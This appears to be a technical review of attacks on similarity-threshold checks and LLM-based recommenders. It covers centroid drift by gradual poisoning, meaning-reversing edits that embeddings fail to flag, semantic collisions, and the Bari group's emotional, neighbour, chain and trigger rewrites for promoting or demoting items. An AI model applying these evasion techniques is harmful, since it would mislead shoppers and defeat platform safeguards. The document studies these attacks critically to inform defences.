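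Honest edits move an item away from its first version more slowly if they have no common direction. When each edit turns the item by 11.5° in a random direction, the expected similarity to the first version after *k* edits is 0.98^*k*. This is 0.92 after four edits and first falls below 0.80 at the twelfth. If the edits all go in the same direction, the similarity falls below 0.80 at the fourth. A platform could therefore record each version's similarity to both the previous version and the first. If the similarity to the first falls much faster than the product of the individual steps, the text is moving steadily in one direction, though this can have an innocent cause, such as a seller gradually repositioning a product.

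### Drift in a category average

Category checks are open to a similar attack if the platform keeps updating the category's average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that computes the mean of past data points and flags any new point more than a fixed distance from that mean. They focused on network intrusions, but a check that measures an item's distance from its category average works the same way.

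In this model, the attacker knows the detector and its data, and can add points but can't change existing ones. The best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted zone, on the side nearest the attacker's target. Each accepted point moves the mean a little towards the target, until the target itself is within the radius.

How fast this works depends on which data the detector keeps. If it started with *n* points and keeps everything, *i* malicious points can move the mean by at most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) radii. If it keeps only *n* points' worth of data, replacing old data with new, they can move it by *i*/*n* radii. For a category that starts with 1,000 descriptions, shifting the mean by two radii would take at least 6,389 malicious texts in the first case and 2,000 in the second. Keeping everything is safer, but the mean also adapts more and more slowly to honest change.

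Both results assume that the attacker supplies every new point. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the rest are honest, the detector with limited memory has a much stronger guarantee. The expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

radii, however long the attack lasts. A share of 5% can move the mean by 0.053 radii and a share of 15% by 0.18. This version assumes that honest points keep the same distribution, centred on the original mean, and that the detector accepts all of them. Kloft and Laskov then drop the last assumption and have the system reset to a safe state when its false-positive rate passes a set level. If that level is 0.5%, the cap for an attacker with a 5% share rises only slightly, to 0.058 radii.

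They tested the theory on real requests to a web server and 20 kinds of exploit. An attacker who controlled all new data had to replace at most 35% of a 250-request training set before the detector accepted the exploit. With honest traffic mixed in, the formula gave the share of traffic the attacker needed as 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of one of the harder cases, for which the formula gave 15.2%, the attack failed with a 14% share and succeeded with 16%.

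A seller with a few listings in a busy category would therefore find it hard to move the average far. In a niche category with few sellers, a seller may easily be able to supply 15% of the new text. The assumption that honest data is stable may also fail in marketplaces, because product ranges and seasons change.

The cap gives no protection to an item whose seller writes every version. Comparing each edit with the previous version is like running Kloft and Laskov's detector while storing only one text, so ten edits can shift the reference by ten radii. Comparing each edit with the average of all accepted versions would reduce the shift to about two radii in straight-line distance.

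### Certified robustness to changed words

Some researchers have tried to prove that a ranking will withstand an attack even when the ranker takes the words as input. Wu and colleagues define a ranked list as certified if no permitted edit can move a document from outside the top *K* into it. Their method, CertDR, makes many copies of each document, randomly replaces words in each copy with synonyms from a list, and averages the ranker's scores over the copies. Swapping a word for a synonym changes this average only slightly, because the two words share many synonyms, so the random copies are similar before and after the swap.

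The proof measures that overlap. For each word, *o* is the smallest share of its replacement list that also appears in the list of one of its synonyms. If an attacker swaps *E* words, the average score can rise by at most

1 − *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*_*E*

where the product runs over the *E* words with the least overlap. Suppose every word has an overlap of 0.99. Ten swaps could then raise the score by up to 0.10, and 58 swaps, the length of an average passage in the tests, by up to 0.44. Scores run from 0 to 1. To certify a top ten, the gap between the tenth and eleventh scores has to exceed the largest possible rise for any document further down, plus an allowance for sampling error. Small gaps between neighbours are again the obstacle.

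The certificate covers an attacker who swaps every word in the document, as long as each replacement is a synonym on the list. This is a stronger guarantee than the cosine limit offers against a model that takes text as input. But it does not cover the seller who adds a sentence about mountain trails.

With BERT as the ranker and 200 queries per dataset, Wu and colleagues could certify the top ten for only 3.0% of queries on documents and 9.5% on passages. Ranking quality on documents also fell by 18%, from an average of 0.443 to 0.364, on a score that gives 1 when the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 when it is in second, and so on down to tenth. The certificate does not stop documents from moving up among the positions below tenth place. PRADA still lifted 40% of the attacked documents in certified document rankings, although that figure rests on only about six queries.

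*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides random words instead of swapping them, and takes a vote over the copies on which of two documents is more relevant. If the attacker has changed only a few words, hiding many words at random removes some of the changes from most copies. The defender doesn't have to guess which synonyms the attacker will use. Liu and colleagues report certifying the top ten for 58% of queries with a 1–2% loss in ranking quality, compared with 9.5% of queries for CertDR. For changes to as much as 30% of a text, they certify just over 20% of the candidates in the top ten. They put CertDR's loss in quality at 3–5%, well below the 18% in CertDR's own document test, so these comparisons may depend heavily on the data. Their formal definition assumes the attacker replaces words in place, so it doesn't cover added sentences.

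Some certificates cover insertions and deletions, but they apply to text classification rather than ranking. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random tokens from a text and guarantees that a text classifier's output will not change under any attack within a given edit distance. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends this method by adapting the deletion rate.

*PORE* (2023) gives recommenders provable guarantees against poisoned training data. According to *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023), PORE's certificate gives the number of fake users an attacker can inject while a set number of a user's recommendations remain correct. The certificate doesn't cover edits to item text. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) describes random smoothing as hard to apply to recommenders because their inputs are discrete and carry meaning.

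Certification also takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues use 1,000 random copies for each score they estimate. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which looks for certificates that need less computation, uses a baseline of 2,000 model runs. A recommender that scored 50 candidates with 1,000 copies each would need 50,000 model runs per request, whereas a design like Tourani and colleagues' passes the whole candidate list to the language model in one prompt.

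## Ratings and probe tests: what embedding similarity measures

A similarity threshold limits an item's movement, and it is also supposed to show whether a description still means the same thing. That works only if readers would agree that two texts with a high cosine similarity are equivalent. Researchers have tested this by asking people to rate altered texts, and by changing one fact in a sentence to see how much the similarity falls.

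### How people rated supposedly harmless edits

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks on sentiment classifiers, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier labels a positive review negative, or the reverse. To try to preserve the review's meaning, both accept a new word only if its embedding is close enough to the old word's, and TextFooler also compares the whole passages.

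Morris and colleagues took 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack method and dataset, using film reviews and Yelp reviews. Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each one. They saw both versions side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. One TextFooler edit replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film.

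Similarity ratings depend as much on the question raters are asked as on the texts. Mechanical Turk has a ready-made form that asks how similar two sentences are, but Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. Embeddings also tend to score such sentences as similar.

The researchers then looked for limits strict enough that raters would agree the swaps preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between each word and its replacement to 0.9, added a grammar checker, and tried similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 for the whole passage. At 0.98, raters agreed on average. With these limits, TextFooler rarely succeeded.

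| Texts | Average rating, old limits | Average rating, new limits | Attack success, old limits | Attack success, new limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The 0.98 threshold is far above the Bari group's 0.80, and both groups used encoders from the Sentence-BERT family. But 0.98 is not safe on its own either, because Morris and colleagues chose it using texts that already met the word limit. When they removed that limit and kept the other two, attack success rose to between 53% and 87% across five datasets. Nobody rated those texts, but many substitutions that the word limit had blocked evidently met the passage-score threshold. The raters also often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

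Later studies of word substitution mostly agree. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Mechanical Turk workers generally said that the new word did not preserve the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used methods often produce replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

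*Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a more favourable result. Annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap, and it stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and 71% of the texts that an attack had altered. But this test is easier to pass. If an edit changed how long a bottle keeps drinks cold from 12 hours to 24, a rater who looked only at sentiment would pass it, because the new claim sounds at least as good. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) counted three attack studies that didn't consult people.

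### One changed word against a full paraphrase

A probe test changes a sentence in one controlled way and compares its similarity score with that of an honest paraphrase. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) ran one on 29 encoders in *Sentence Smith*. Their software turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, alters one part of the graph, and converts it back into text. They kept only results that an automatic check rated as clear contradictions of the original. Two people reviewed 200 of these, and each judged that the meaning had changed in at least 98%.

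An encoder failed a case if it placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as it placed the paraphrase. The failure rate was 31% when the software substituted an antonym, 29% when it negated something, and 21% when it swapped two roles, as in a tiger biting a snake instead of the snake biting the tiger. The rate was about 10% when the software deleted a detail and 9% when it used a broader term, such as "animal" for "snake".

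The encoders did much worse when the honest paraphrases used different words. On a combined score where 1 is perfect, all-mpnet-base-v2 reached 0.90 on paraphrases that reused most of the original wording but 0.69 on freer ones.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working check of the kind a marketplace might use. The check was part of an AI agent system and was meant to catch rewritten instructions that no longer matched the original, flagging any with a cosine similarity below 0.60. It flagged none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to "administer" it, and scored 0.96. The lowest score was 0.832, so a threshold of 0.80 would also have missed all 56.

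Raising the threshold further would not have fixed this check, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the same range as the harmful edits. For each type of edit, Frias measured how often a faithful rewrite scored higher than a harmful edit, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was about 44% for negations. For changed quantities and units, it was 16% in one set of texts and 7% in another, so the harmful edits usually scored as closer to the original than the faithful rewrites did.

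A reversed instruction can stay closer to the original's embedding than a faithful restatement does, because reversing it takes only a word or two while restating it replaces nearly every word. Frias measured word overlap as the share of all the words in either text that appear in both, and it averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. Across nine encoder configurations and 20 sentences, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons.

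When Frias built pairs with equal word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more than the paraphrase did in 29 of 36 comparisons. On these pairs, the two best encoders ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Embeddings therefore contain information about reversals, but differences in wording can mask it. The best threshold also shifted by a median of 0.26 between texts with high and low overlap, so a single threshold fits both poorly.

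One possible repair is a rule that takes word overlap into account. Frias fitted such a rule to the matched pairs, then tested it on the same two sets of harmful edits and faithful rewrites as the working check. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful edits flagged and the share of faithful rewrites passed, was 0.75 on one set and 0.53 on the other, which came from a separate writing session. Guessing would give 0.50. The study is small, with a single author, ten pairs for each combination of conditions, and labels from one annotator. Its texts are short software and clinical instructions, so the exact rates may not apply to product descriptions.

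Other encoders show the same weakness. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about Fulbright grants and the same sentence with "not" added had a similarity of 0.98. The same encoder scored two versions of the sentence that differed by two words but had the same meaning lower, at 0.96. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders failed a simple negation example.

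*From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.28 between similarity and correctness for 505 answers to questions about process development. A threshold set at the median similarity in each group of questions would have rejected 46% of the answers judged correct and accepted 29% of those judged wrong.

Paraphrases don't always score lower than texts whose meaning has changed. *GSM-SEM* (2026) uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare school maths questions with altered versions, and the paraphrases scored higher than versions with different entities and facts. But the versions with different facts had gone through two rounds of changes, so they are a poor guide to how a single-word edit would score.

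### Numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders score an answer with the right number above one with a wrong number. For a question about who owns over 15% of a company, an answer saying that an investor holds 20% should score higher than one saying 5%. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, the right answer scored higher only 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and the smaller, older type averaged 51%.

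The best single result was NV-Embed-v2's 74% on decimals such as 0.8. For two-digit whole numbers, like the 12 and 24 on the water bottle, no encoder did better than 55.2%, and the small MiniLM-L6 got 51.1%.

This evidence is indirect. Choosing an answer requires an encoder to relate "over 15%" to 20%, but an encoder that fails at this could still produce a different embedding when the number changes, which a check on edits needs. That difference would also have to be larger than the one an ordinary rewording causes, and Frias's results on quantities suggest that it often isn't.

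### What the encoder learned to call similar

How an encoder scores altered sentences depends heavily on its training data. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) built HEROS, a set of test sentences, by changing one word or adding a negation in 1,000 Reddit comments, and scored the results with 60 encoders. Encoders trained on paraphrases and contradictions mostly gave negated sentences low similarity scores. Those trained only to match questions with answers gave them high scores, which makes sense because "no, it isn't" answers a question as well as "yes, it is".

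General-purpose encoders trained on 1.17 billion sentence pairs, the family that includes all-MiniLM-L6-v2, mostly gave a sentence higher similarity to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym. Datasets that teach contradiction made up only 0.24% of their training pairs. Two encoders with almost identical benchmark averages, 81.07 and 81.12, differed greatly in how they encoded negation, so these averages don't reveal the difference.

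The geometric limit on score changes holds only if the check uses the same encoder as the retriever, but training for retrieval may make an encoder insensitive to the changes that mislead buyers. A platform could run two checks, one with the retriever's encoder to limit how far the embedding moves and one with an encoder trained on contradictions. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes how to train encoders further on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. In Frias's test, though, switching the deployed check to one of the encoders that had done best on matched pairs did not help. Its balanced accuracy on the separately written texts was 0.43.

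### Unrelated texts with high scores

The opposite error is a high similarity score for unrelated texts. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, used optimisation to find such texts, which they call semantic collisions. A model that detects duplicate questions classified these unrelated texts as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. In document search, inserting collisions into irrelevant documents moved them from a median rank of 1,000 to around 10. Many collisions were gibberish, which a perplexity check could catch, but they also produced versions designed to evade it.

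Song and colleagues' method assumes that the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. This is realistic for a platform that uses a public encoder such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which anyone can download. They left attacks on hidden models to future work, and they tested questions, documents, replies and summaries rather than edits to a stored description, so their success rates don't apply directly to a check against a reference text. They do show that a high similarity score doesn't prove that two texts share a subject when someone is optimising against the model.

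Unrelated texts can also score high because some encoders place their embeddings in a narrow range of directions. Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the similarity of 250,000 random sentence pairs and using the result as a baseline. A platform could do the same with random pairs from its own catalogue, preferably within one category. If descriptions of two random water bottles typically score 0.75, a threshold of 0.80 means very little.

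### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that learns user and item embeddings from past behaviour and predicts interest from their dot products. Training usually includes a penalty that discourages extreme values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item embedding matrices, multiplying any dimension of every item embedding by some factor and dividing the same dimension of every user embedding by that factor leaves all the predictions unchanged.

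Rescaling an embedding dimension can change the cosine similarity between items. For example, two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0. Tripling the first number in each gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a similarity of 8/10 = 0.80. Dividing it by three instead gives −0.80. Nothing in the training data favors any of these values over the others. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which the similarity between any two different items is zero.

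The proof covers only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep ones. Even in linear models, the cosines are unique if the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, though they may still not be the best measure of meaning. One remedy they suggest is to train on cosine similarity itself, and the developers of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 did this, according to its model card. The proof is therefore a reason to be cautious about reusing a recommender's behavioural embeddings to check text, but it doesn't show that a sentence encoder's scores are arbitrary.

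Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, give a more favourable interpretation of cosine similarity. They transform embeddings so that each axis has a readable meaning, and the cosine becomes the sum of the agreement on each axis. This suggests why a description made false by changing one fact can still score high, since it agrees with the original about nearly everything else.

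### Three edits to one description

The water bottle's description is a useful test case for these findings. One seller rewrites it completely ("Stainless thermal flask, 0.75 litres…") without changing the facts. Another changes "12 hours" to "24 hours". A third adds "Loved by hikers on every mountain trail."

The full paraphrase is the most likely of the three to fall below a threshold because it shares no words with the original, and the encoders in the probe tests had the most trouble with such paraphrases. *PTEB* (2025) also reports that encoders' average scores fell on 18 of 20 standard datasets when a language model paraphrased the texts.

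The switch to 24 hours is the least likely to be flagged, since only one word changes and encoders handle numbers poorly. A platform that raises its threshold to catch this edit will probably flag honest paraphrases long before it succeeds.

The effect of adding the sentence of praise is harder to predict, because none of these probe tests added one. The length of the description should matter most, since one added sentence barely changes the embedding of a long text. The subject should matter too, because mountain trails are new to this description and should change its embedding more than "excellent quality", which would fit almost any product page. A threshold is therefore more likely to catch the praise in a short description than in a long one, whether or not the praise is true.

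### From film reviews to product pages

The rating studies mostly used reviews, where the main thing to preserve is an opinion. Product text is full of facts that determine whether a purchase is right. Whether two product descriptions count as "the same" depends on the purpose of the comparison. *PURE* (2026), a benchmark for matching products, counts two listings as the same item if they agree on category, brand, model, structure and style. To count as the same variant, they must also agree on details such as colour, size, quantity and capacity. A rater asked only whether an edit preserves the meaning could apply either standard.

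*WeMM-Ecom* (2026) describes a model for WeChat's shopping service. Its training questions include some that require the model to tell a 250 g pack from a 500 g one, because general text collections rarely provide that level of detail. People who work with product data may also be lenient about small differences. In *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026), reviewers who manually checked product attributes treated "waterproof" and "water-resistant" as equivalent. That may be reasonable when tidying a catalogue, but the difference matters to someone buying a phone case for swimming.

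None of the probe tests was designed to cover changes of material or compatibility, either. Replacing "steel" with "aluminium" is neither a negation nor an antonym, and a charger listed for the wrong phone may differ from the correct listing by one character in a model number. Results from ordinary prose also may not hold for product titles, many of which aren't full sentences. To find out what a score of 0.80 means on a product page, researchers would have to show shoppers honest and misleading edits to real listings and ask whether they would still get the product they wanted.

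## Attack experiments on retrieval-augmented recommenders

A probe test can show how an encoder scores an edit, but not whether the edit changes an item's ranking in a working recommender. The most direct evidence on that comes from three experiments the Bari group published in 2025. Nazary and colleagues changed film tags in *Poison-RAG* and descriptions in the *Stealthy* study and the resource study, which both set the 0.80 threshold.

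All three studies use MovieLens data and test attacks meant to promote obscure films and demote popular ones. The resource study's version has 610 users, 9,724 films and about 100,000 ratings, but Nazary and colleagues tested only 120 randomly chosen users to save time. They used the earliest 70% of each user's ratings for training and the rest to test the recommendations. For *Poison-RAG* they kept only users with 20 to 100 ratings, which left 365 users and 3,079 films.

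### The attacker's problem

The two description studies define the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a set *P* of films and replaces each film's description *D*ᵢ with a new one, *D*′ᵢ:

maximise Σ ΔExposure(*i*), summed over the films *i* in *P*

subject to *H*(*D*ᵢ, *D*′ᵢ) ≤ δ|*D*ᵢ| and Sim(*D*ᵢ, *D*′ᵢ) ≥ 0.80

To demote a film, the attacker minimises the same sum. *H* is the token edit distance, Sim is the Sentence-BERT similarity, and the edit budget δ is 10%, or 40% in part of the resource study. ΔExposure here means the change in a film's rank, not in how often it appears, and the rank is measured either among the retrieved candidates or in the final list.

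The experiments don't solve this problem. A language model writes an edit in a given style, and the researchers measure the film's resulting position. Neither paper describes trying several wordings on the recommender and keeping the best. A failed edit therefore shows only that one style of writing failed, and an attacker who tested many versions might do better. In principle, an edit with a similarity of 0.80 to the original text could change the score by up to 0.632.

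In *Poison-RAG*, the attacker changes one, three or five tags per film and can observe the recommendations but not the model's internals. The attacker aims both to promote obscure films and to hide popular ones. The attack has no word budget or similarity threshold, and it uses similarity only to choose tags, preferring those whose embeddings are close to the film's own.

### Kinds of edit

The description studies test four kinds of edit, and illustrate them on an 11-word description of a film called *Wings of Hope*.

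Emotional edits add praise such as "exhilarating" to promote a film, or criticism such as "lackluster" to demote it. Neighbour edits borrow phrases from films at the other end of the popularity scale, so an obscure film gets wording from popular ones. Chain edits combine the two. The resource study adds a fourth kind, the trigger edit, which inserts a fixed phrase word for word. Nobody has trained the model to react to this phrase, so the trigger edit is not a backdoor, despite its name.

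The trigger example claims that the film won several Oscars, which a platform could check against a list of winners. The neighbour example mentions another film by name, which software could search for. Neither method would catch praise such as "exhilarating", which makes no factual claim and names no other film.

The researchers compared a local tag attack, which takes tags from similar films in other popularity classes, with a global tag attack, which uses one pool of tags for the whole catalogue.

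### Tags: popular films fell, obscure films did not rise

Nazary and colleagues measured the effect of altered tags using popularity lift, which is higher when the recommendation lists favour popular films more. Local edits reduced it slightly. When the system weighted user profiles by rating, five altered tags per film lowered it from 0.931 to 0.875. Global edits with three altered tags raised it to 1.854, almost double the starting value and the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

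Under both attacks, coverage of obscure films in the lists fell in every setting, so the paper's conclusion that most settings failed to raise it substantially is an understatement. The hit rate for obscure films, which measures how often the lists contain relevant ones, also fell, in one case from 0.0909 to 0.0303. All the hit rates for these films fit multiples of 1/66, so the number of hits in that case probably fell from six to two.

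The researchers repeated the attacks after filling gaps in the catalogue with machine-written descriptions and tags. They suggest that adding text is a partial defence, because films of middling popularity held steady or did better, but those films were not the targets. For popular films, the added text made the attack stronger. Changing one tag locally cut their hit rate from 0.323 to 0.302 on the original data, and from 0.375 to 0.198 with the added text.

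Adding the text to the catalogue also changed the recommendations before any attack. With profiles weighted by recency, popularity lift rose from 0.94 to 1.36, a far bigger change than any local attack caused on the original data. Altering one tag per film then lowered it to 0.93, roughly its level before the text was added, so the attack's effect is hard to interpret as damage.

### Descriptions: the encoder mattered more than the edit

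The *Stealthy* study has the best-known result of the three. With OpenAI embeddings, chain edits improved the average rank of obscure films in the final list from 7.00 to 4.67. Nazary and colleagues conclude that small rewrites are "demonstrably effective in shifting final recommendations".

Their results allow 36 comparisons with an unattacked baseline. They tested three kinds of edit in both directions with two encoders, and measured rank among the candidates and in two versions of the final list. The language model received a structured user profile in one version and a profile written by a language model in the other. The table counts how often the average rank moved in the intended direction.

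| Attack | Stage | OpenAI embeddings | Sentence Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Candidates | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Promotion | Final list | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Demotion | Candidates | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Demotion | Final list | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Promotion succeeded in nine of 18 comparisons, eight of them with OpenAI embeddings. Demotion succeeded in two of 18, and both changes were tiny (5.72 to 5.87, and 4.96 to 5.00). In the other 16, the popular films moved closer to the top.

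The demotion results are much weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. Nazary and colleagues write that chain edits again caused the largest rank changes and so degraded the targeted films more. Among the candidates retrieved with OpenAI embeddings, chain edits did cause the largest change, but they moved the popular films up about five places, from 25.56 to 20.60.

The paper also proposes that the language model's re-ranking amplifies subtle cues in the wording, making the OpenAI version more sensitive. But much of the difference seems to come from the embeddings, because the two encoders already differed at retrieval, before a language model had processed any candidate's description. At that stage, chain edits meant to promote items improved their average rank from 31.5 to 25.2 with OpenAI embeddings but worsened it from 21.0 to 32.2 with Sentence Transformers.

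### What an average rank leaves out

Average rank is also a poor measure of exposure here. In both description studies, every average at the retrieval stage is between 19 and 33. A random place in a list of 50 would average 25.5. An obscure film in a catalogue of thousands should rank in the hundreds or lower for most users, so the averages almost certainly include only users who had the film on their list.

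A successful promotion can then look like a failure. Suppose a film appears in two users' lists, in third and fifth place, for an average rank of 4. An edit keeps it in those places and adds it to eight more users' lists in 14th place. Five times as many users now see the film, but its average rank has worsened from 4 to 12.

In the *Stealthy* study, the only promotion that worked with Sentence Transformers had an average rank of exactly 1.00, so every counted appearance was in first place. The same edit averaged 7.50 with the other kind of user profile. The paper doesn't report how many appearances each average includes, but an exact 1.00 may well come from a single user.

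The resource study also reports how often the target films appeared, so the counts can be recovered. With Sentence Transformers and a profile written by a language model, the unedited obscure films appeared in the final lists at a rate of 0.00197, with an average rank of 3.5556. These figures match nine appearances out of 4,560 (120 users times 38 films), with ranks that sum to 32. In the promotion tests, 29 of the 30 pairs of rate and average rank fit this total. In the demotion tests, 29 of 30 fit a total of 7,080 (120 users times 59 films). The average ranks in this study therefore leave out users who were not shown the film.

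These are the reconstructed counts for promotion, where higher numbers mean a more successful attack. Each cell gives the count for the structured profile first, then the count for the profile written by a language model.

| Edit meant to promote | Sentence Transformers | OpenAI | LLaMA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 / 9 | 6 / 2 | 23 / 19 |
| Emotional | 9 / 8 | 11 / 9 | 15 / 14 |
| Neighbour | 4 / 4 | 7 / 4 | 13 / 10 |
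| Chain | 10 / 10 | 5 / 4 | 18 / 11 |
| Trigger | 17 / 10 | 7 / 3 | 38 / 33 |

For demotion, a lower number means the attack worked.

| Edit meant to demote | Sentence Transformers | OpenAI | LLaMA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 / 99 | 55 / 60 | 114 / 100 |
| Emotional | 120 / 108 | 92 / 94 | 18 / 24 |
| Neighbour | 82 / 68 | 94 / 109 | 138 / 133 |
| Chain | 111 / 98 | 48 / 53 | 20 / 21 |
| Trigger | 112 / 125 | 81 / 85 | 41 / 48 |

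The attacks moved exposure in the intended direction in 11 of 24 comparisons for promotion and 11 of 24 for demotion.

### Large effects with LLaMA3, small counts elsewhere

The clearest effects are the demotions with LLaMA3 embeddings. At the retrieval stage, trigger phrases cut the rate at which popular films appeared by 83%, from 0.0116 to 0.0020. In the final lists, the films' appearances fell by about half or more, and emotional and chain edits reduced them even further. If appearances were independent, a count of 114 would typically vary by about 11 by chance, so a fall to 20 is very unlikely to be noise.

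However, LLaMA3 was also much worse than the other two encoders at recommending films, so a platform comparing the three would have little reason to choose it. Before any attack, its recall at the retrieval stage (the share of a user's held-back films that the system found) was 0.037, compared with 0.077 and 0.078 for the others.

With OpenAI embeddings, emotional edits raised the number of appearances from two to nine with one kind of profile and from six to eleven with the other. These are large relative increases, but they amount to only five to seven extra appearances out of 4,560 chances, and a few users could account for them. Nazary and colleagues mark a trigger edit as one of their successes because it improved the average rank from 5.00 to 2.33, but those averages are based on two appearances before the edit and three after it. Their discussion credits this improvement to Sentence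 Transformers, although the results table lists it under OpenAI. With Sentence Transformers, trigger edits worsened the average rank in the final list for both kinds of profile.

Some edits meant to promote obscure films made them less likely to be retrieved. With Sentence Transformers, emotional edits cut the films' retrieval rate from 0.0110 to 0.0018, and neighbour edits cut it to 0.0022. The same two kinds of edit also worsened the average rank with this encoder in the *Stealthy* study. One possible explanation is that general praise dilutes what a description says about the film's subject. The embedding then moves away from the few users whose tastes match that subject, without moving towards anyone else in particular.

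With OpenAI embeddings, positive emotional edits meant to promote an item and negative ones meant to demote it both increased how often it appeared. This would fit the probe tests, where many encoders placed a reversed sentence close to the original. A negative edit can leave the topic of a description unchanged, as when it calls a space adventure lacklustre.

But the attacked OpenAI runs may have differed from the baseline in more than the rewritten text. Each of the four promotion attacks also raised the system's recall at retrieval, from 0.078 to between 0.089 and 0.102. Rewriting the text of 38 films that few people had rated should barely affect how well the system finds other films. If the attacked runs used different users or settings from the baseline, that could explain both the higher recall and the extra appearances.

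With LLaMA3, all four kinds of promotion edit raised the films' retrieval rate, from 0.0081 to between 0.0138 and 0.0211. Trigger edits also raised the number of times the films appeared in the final lists, but the other three kinds lowered it. The language model may have ranked the reworded films less favorably than the encoder did. This is uncertain because the two rates don't seem to measure the same thing. A film can't reach the final list unless the retriever selects it first, yet several of the reported rates are higher for the final list than for retrieval. The retrieval rate may count only the top few of the 50 candidates.

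None of the experiments included a harmless rewrite, such as a neutral paraphrase of the same length, as a control. It is therefore unclear whether films moved because of the praise or borrowed phrases, or simply because the text changed.

Nazary and colleagues also tested the larger budget of 40%, but only with OpenAI embeddings. For demotion, it increased the effect of emotional and trigger edits on average rank, but only emotional edits clearly reduced how often the films appeared. For promotion, it hardly changed average rank for some kinds of edit, but it strengthened the effect of chain and trigger edits on how often the films appeared. The larger budget therefore strengthened some attacks even though the similarity threshold stayed at 0.80.

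### Were the edits stealthy?

The *Stealthy* study did not test its attacks against any detector, although its abstract describes them as "eluding naive detection". The researchers counted an edit as stealthy if it met their own limits on similarity and changed tokens. Yang and colleagues, who did run detectors on other attacks, observe that earlier work on detecting triggers in recommenders mostly looked for unnatural tokens and left fluent rewrites largely unexplored.

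Neither description study reports how similar the edited texts were to the originals. The 0.80 threshold is only a minimum. If most edits scored 0.97, a platform could set a much stricter threshold and still miss them, whereas a slightly stricter one might catch nearly all of them if most scored just above 0.80. Anyone with the resource study's files could quickly calculate the distribution of scores.

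It is also unclear whether the edits kept to their budget. In the *Stealthy* study, which set a 10% budget, the original description has 11 words, the emotional edit has 25, and the neighbour edit printed beside it has 27. The four examples in the resource study have between 18 and 25 words, so they exceed even the 40% budget, which allows four changes. All these examples describe a film that may be invented, and edits to longer descriptions could have stayed within the limit. But the examples are the only edits printed in the papers, and a simple word count would flag all of them.

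The resource study argues that the attacks are difficult to detect, partly because they hardly changed the recommender's overall accuracy. This is a fair conclusion for a platform that monitors only overall accuracy, and the paper makes that narrower point too, but it doesn't follow for a platform that examines the text.

Overall accuracy could hardly have changed much, because even in the most successful promotion, the 38 target films took only 38 places across the final lists of all 120 users. Replacing those 38 descriptions with random letters would probably leave average accuracy just as stable, although any reader would notice the damage at once. Accuracy depends on how many films the attacker edits and how much those films matter to users, so it is a poor measure of how suspicious the edits look.

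Accuracy wasn't always stable, either. Nazary and colleagues describe the largest accuracy drops in the *Stealthy* study as typically a few percentage points. In one demotion test, recall fell from 0.0972 to 0.0740, a drop of 2.3 percentage points but almost a quarter of the starting value. Some of that may be noise. Before any attack, the same system with the same encoder and kind of profile had a recall of 0.0853 in the promotion tests and 0.0972 in the demotion tests. Either some attacks visibly harmed accuracy, or the measurements vary too much to show that it was stable.

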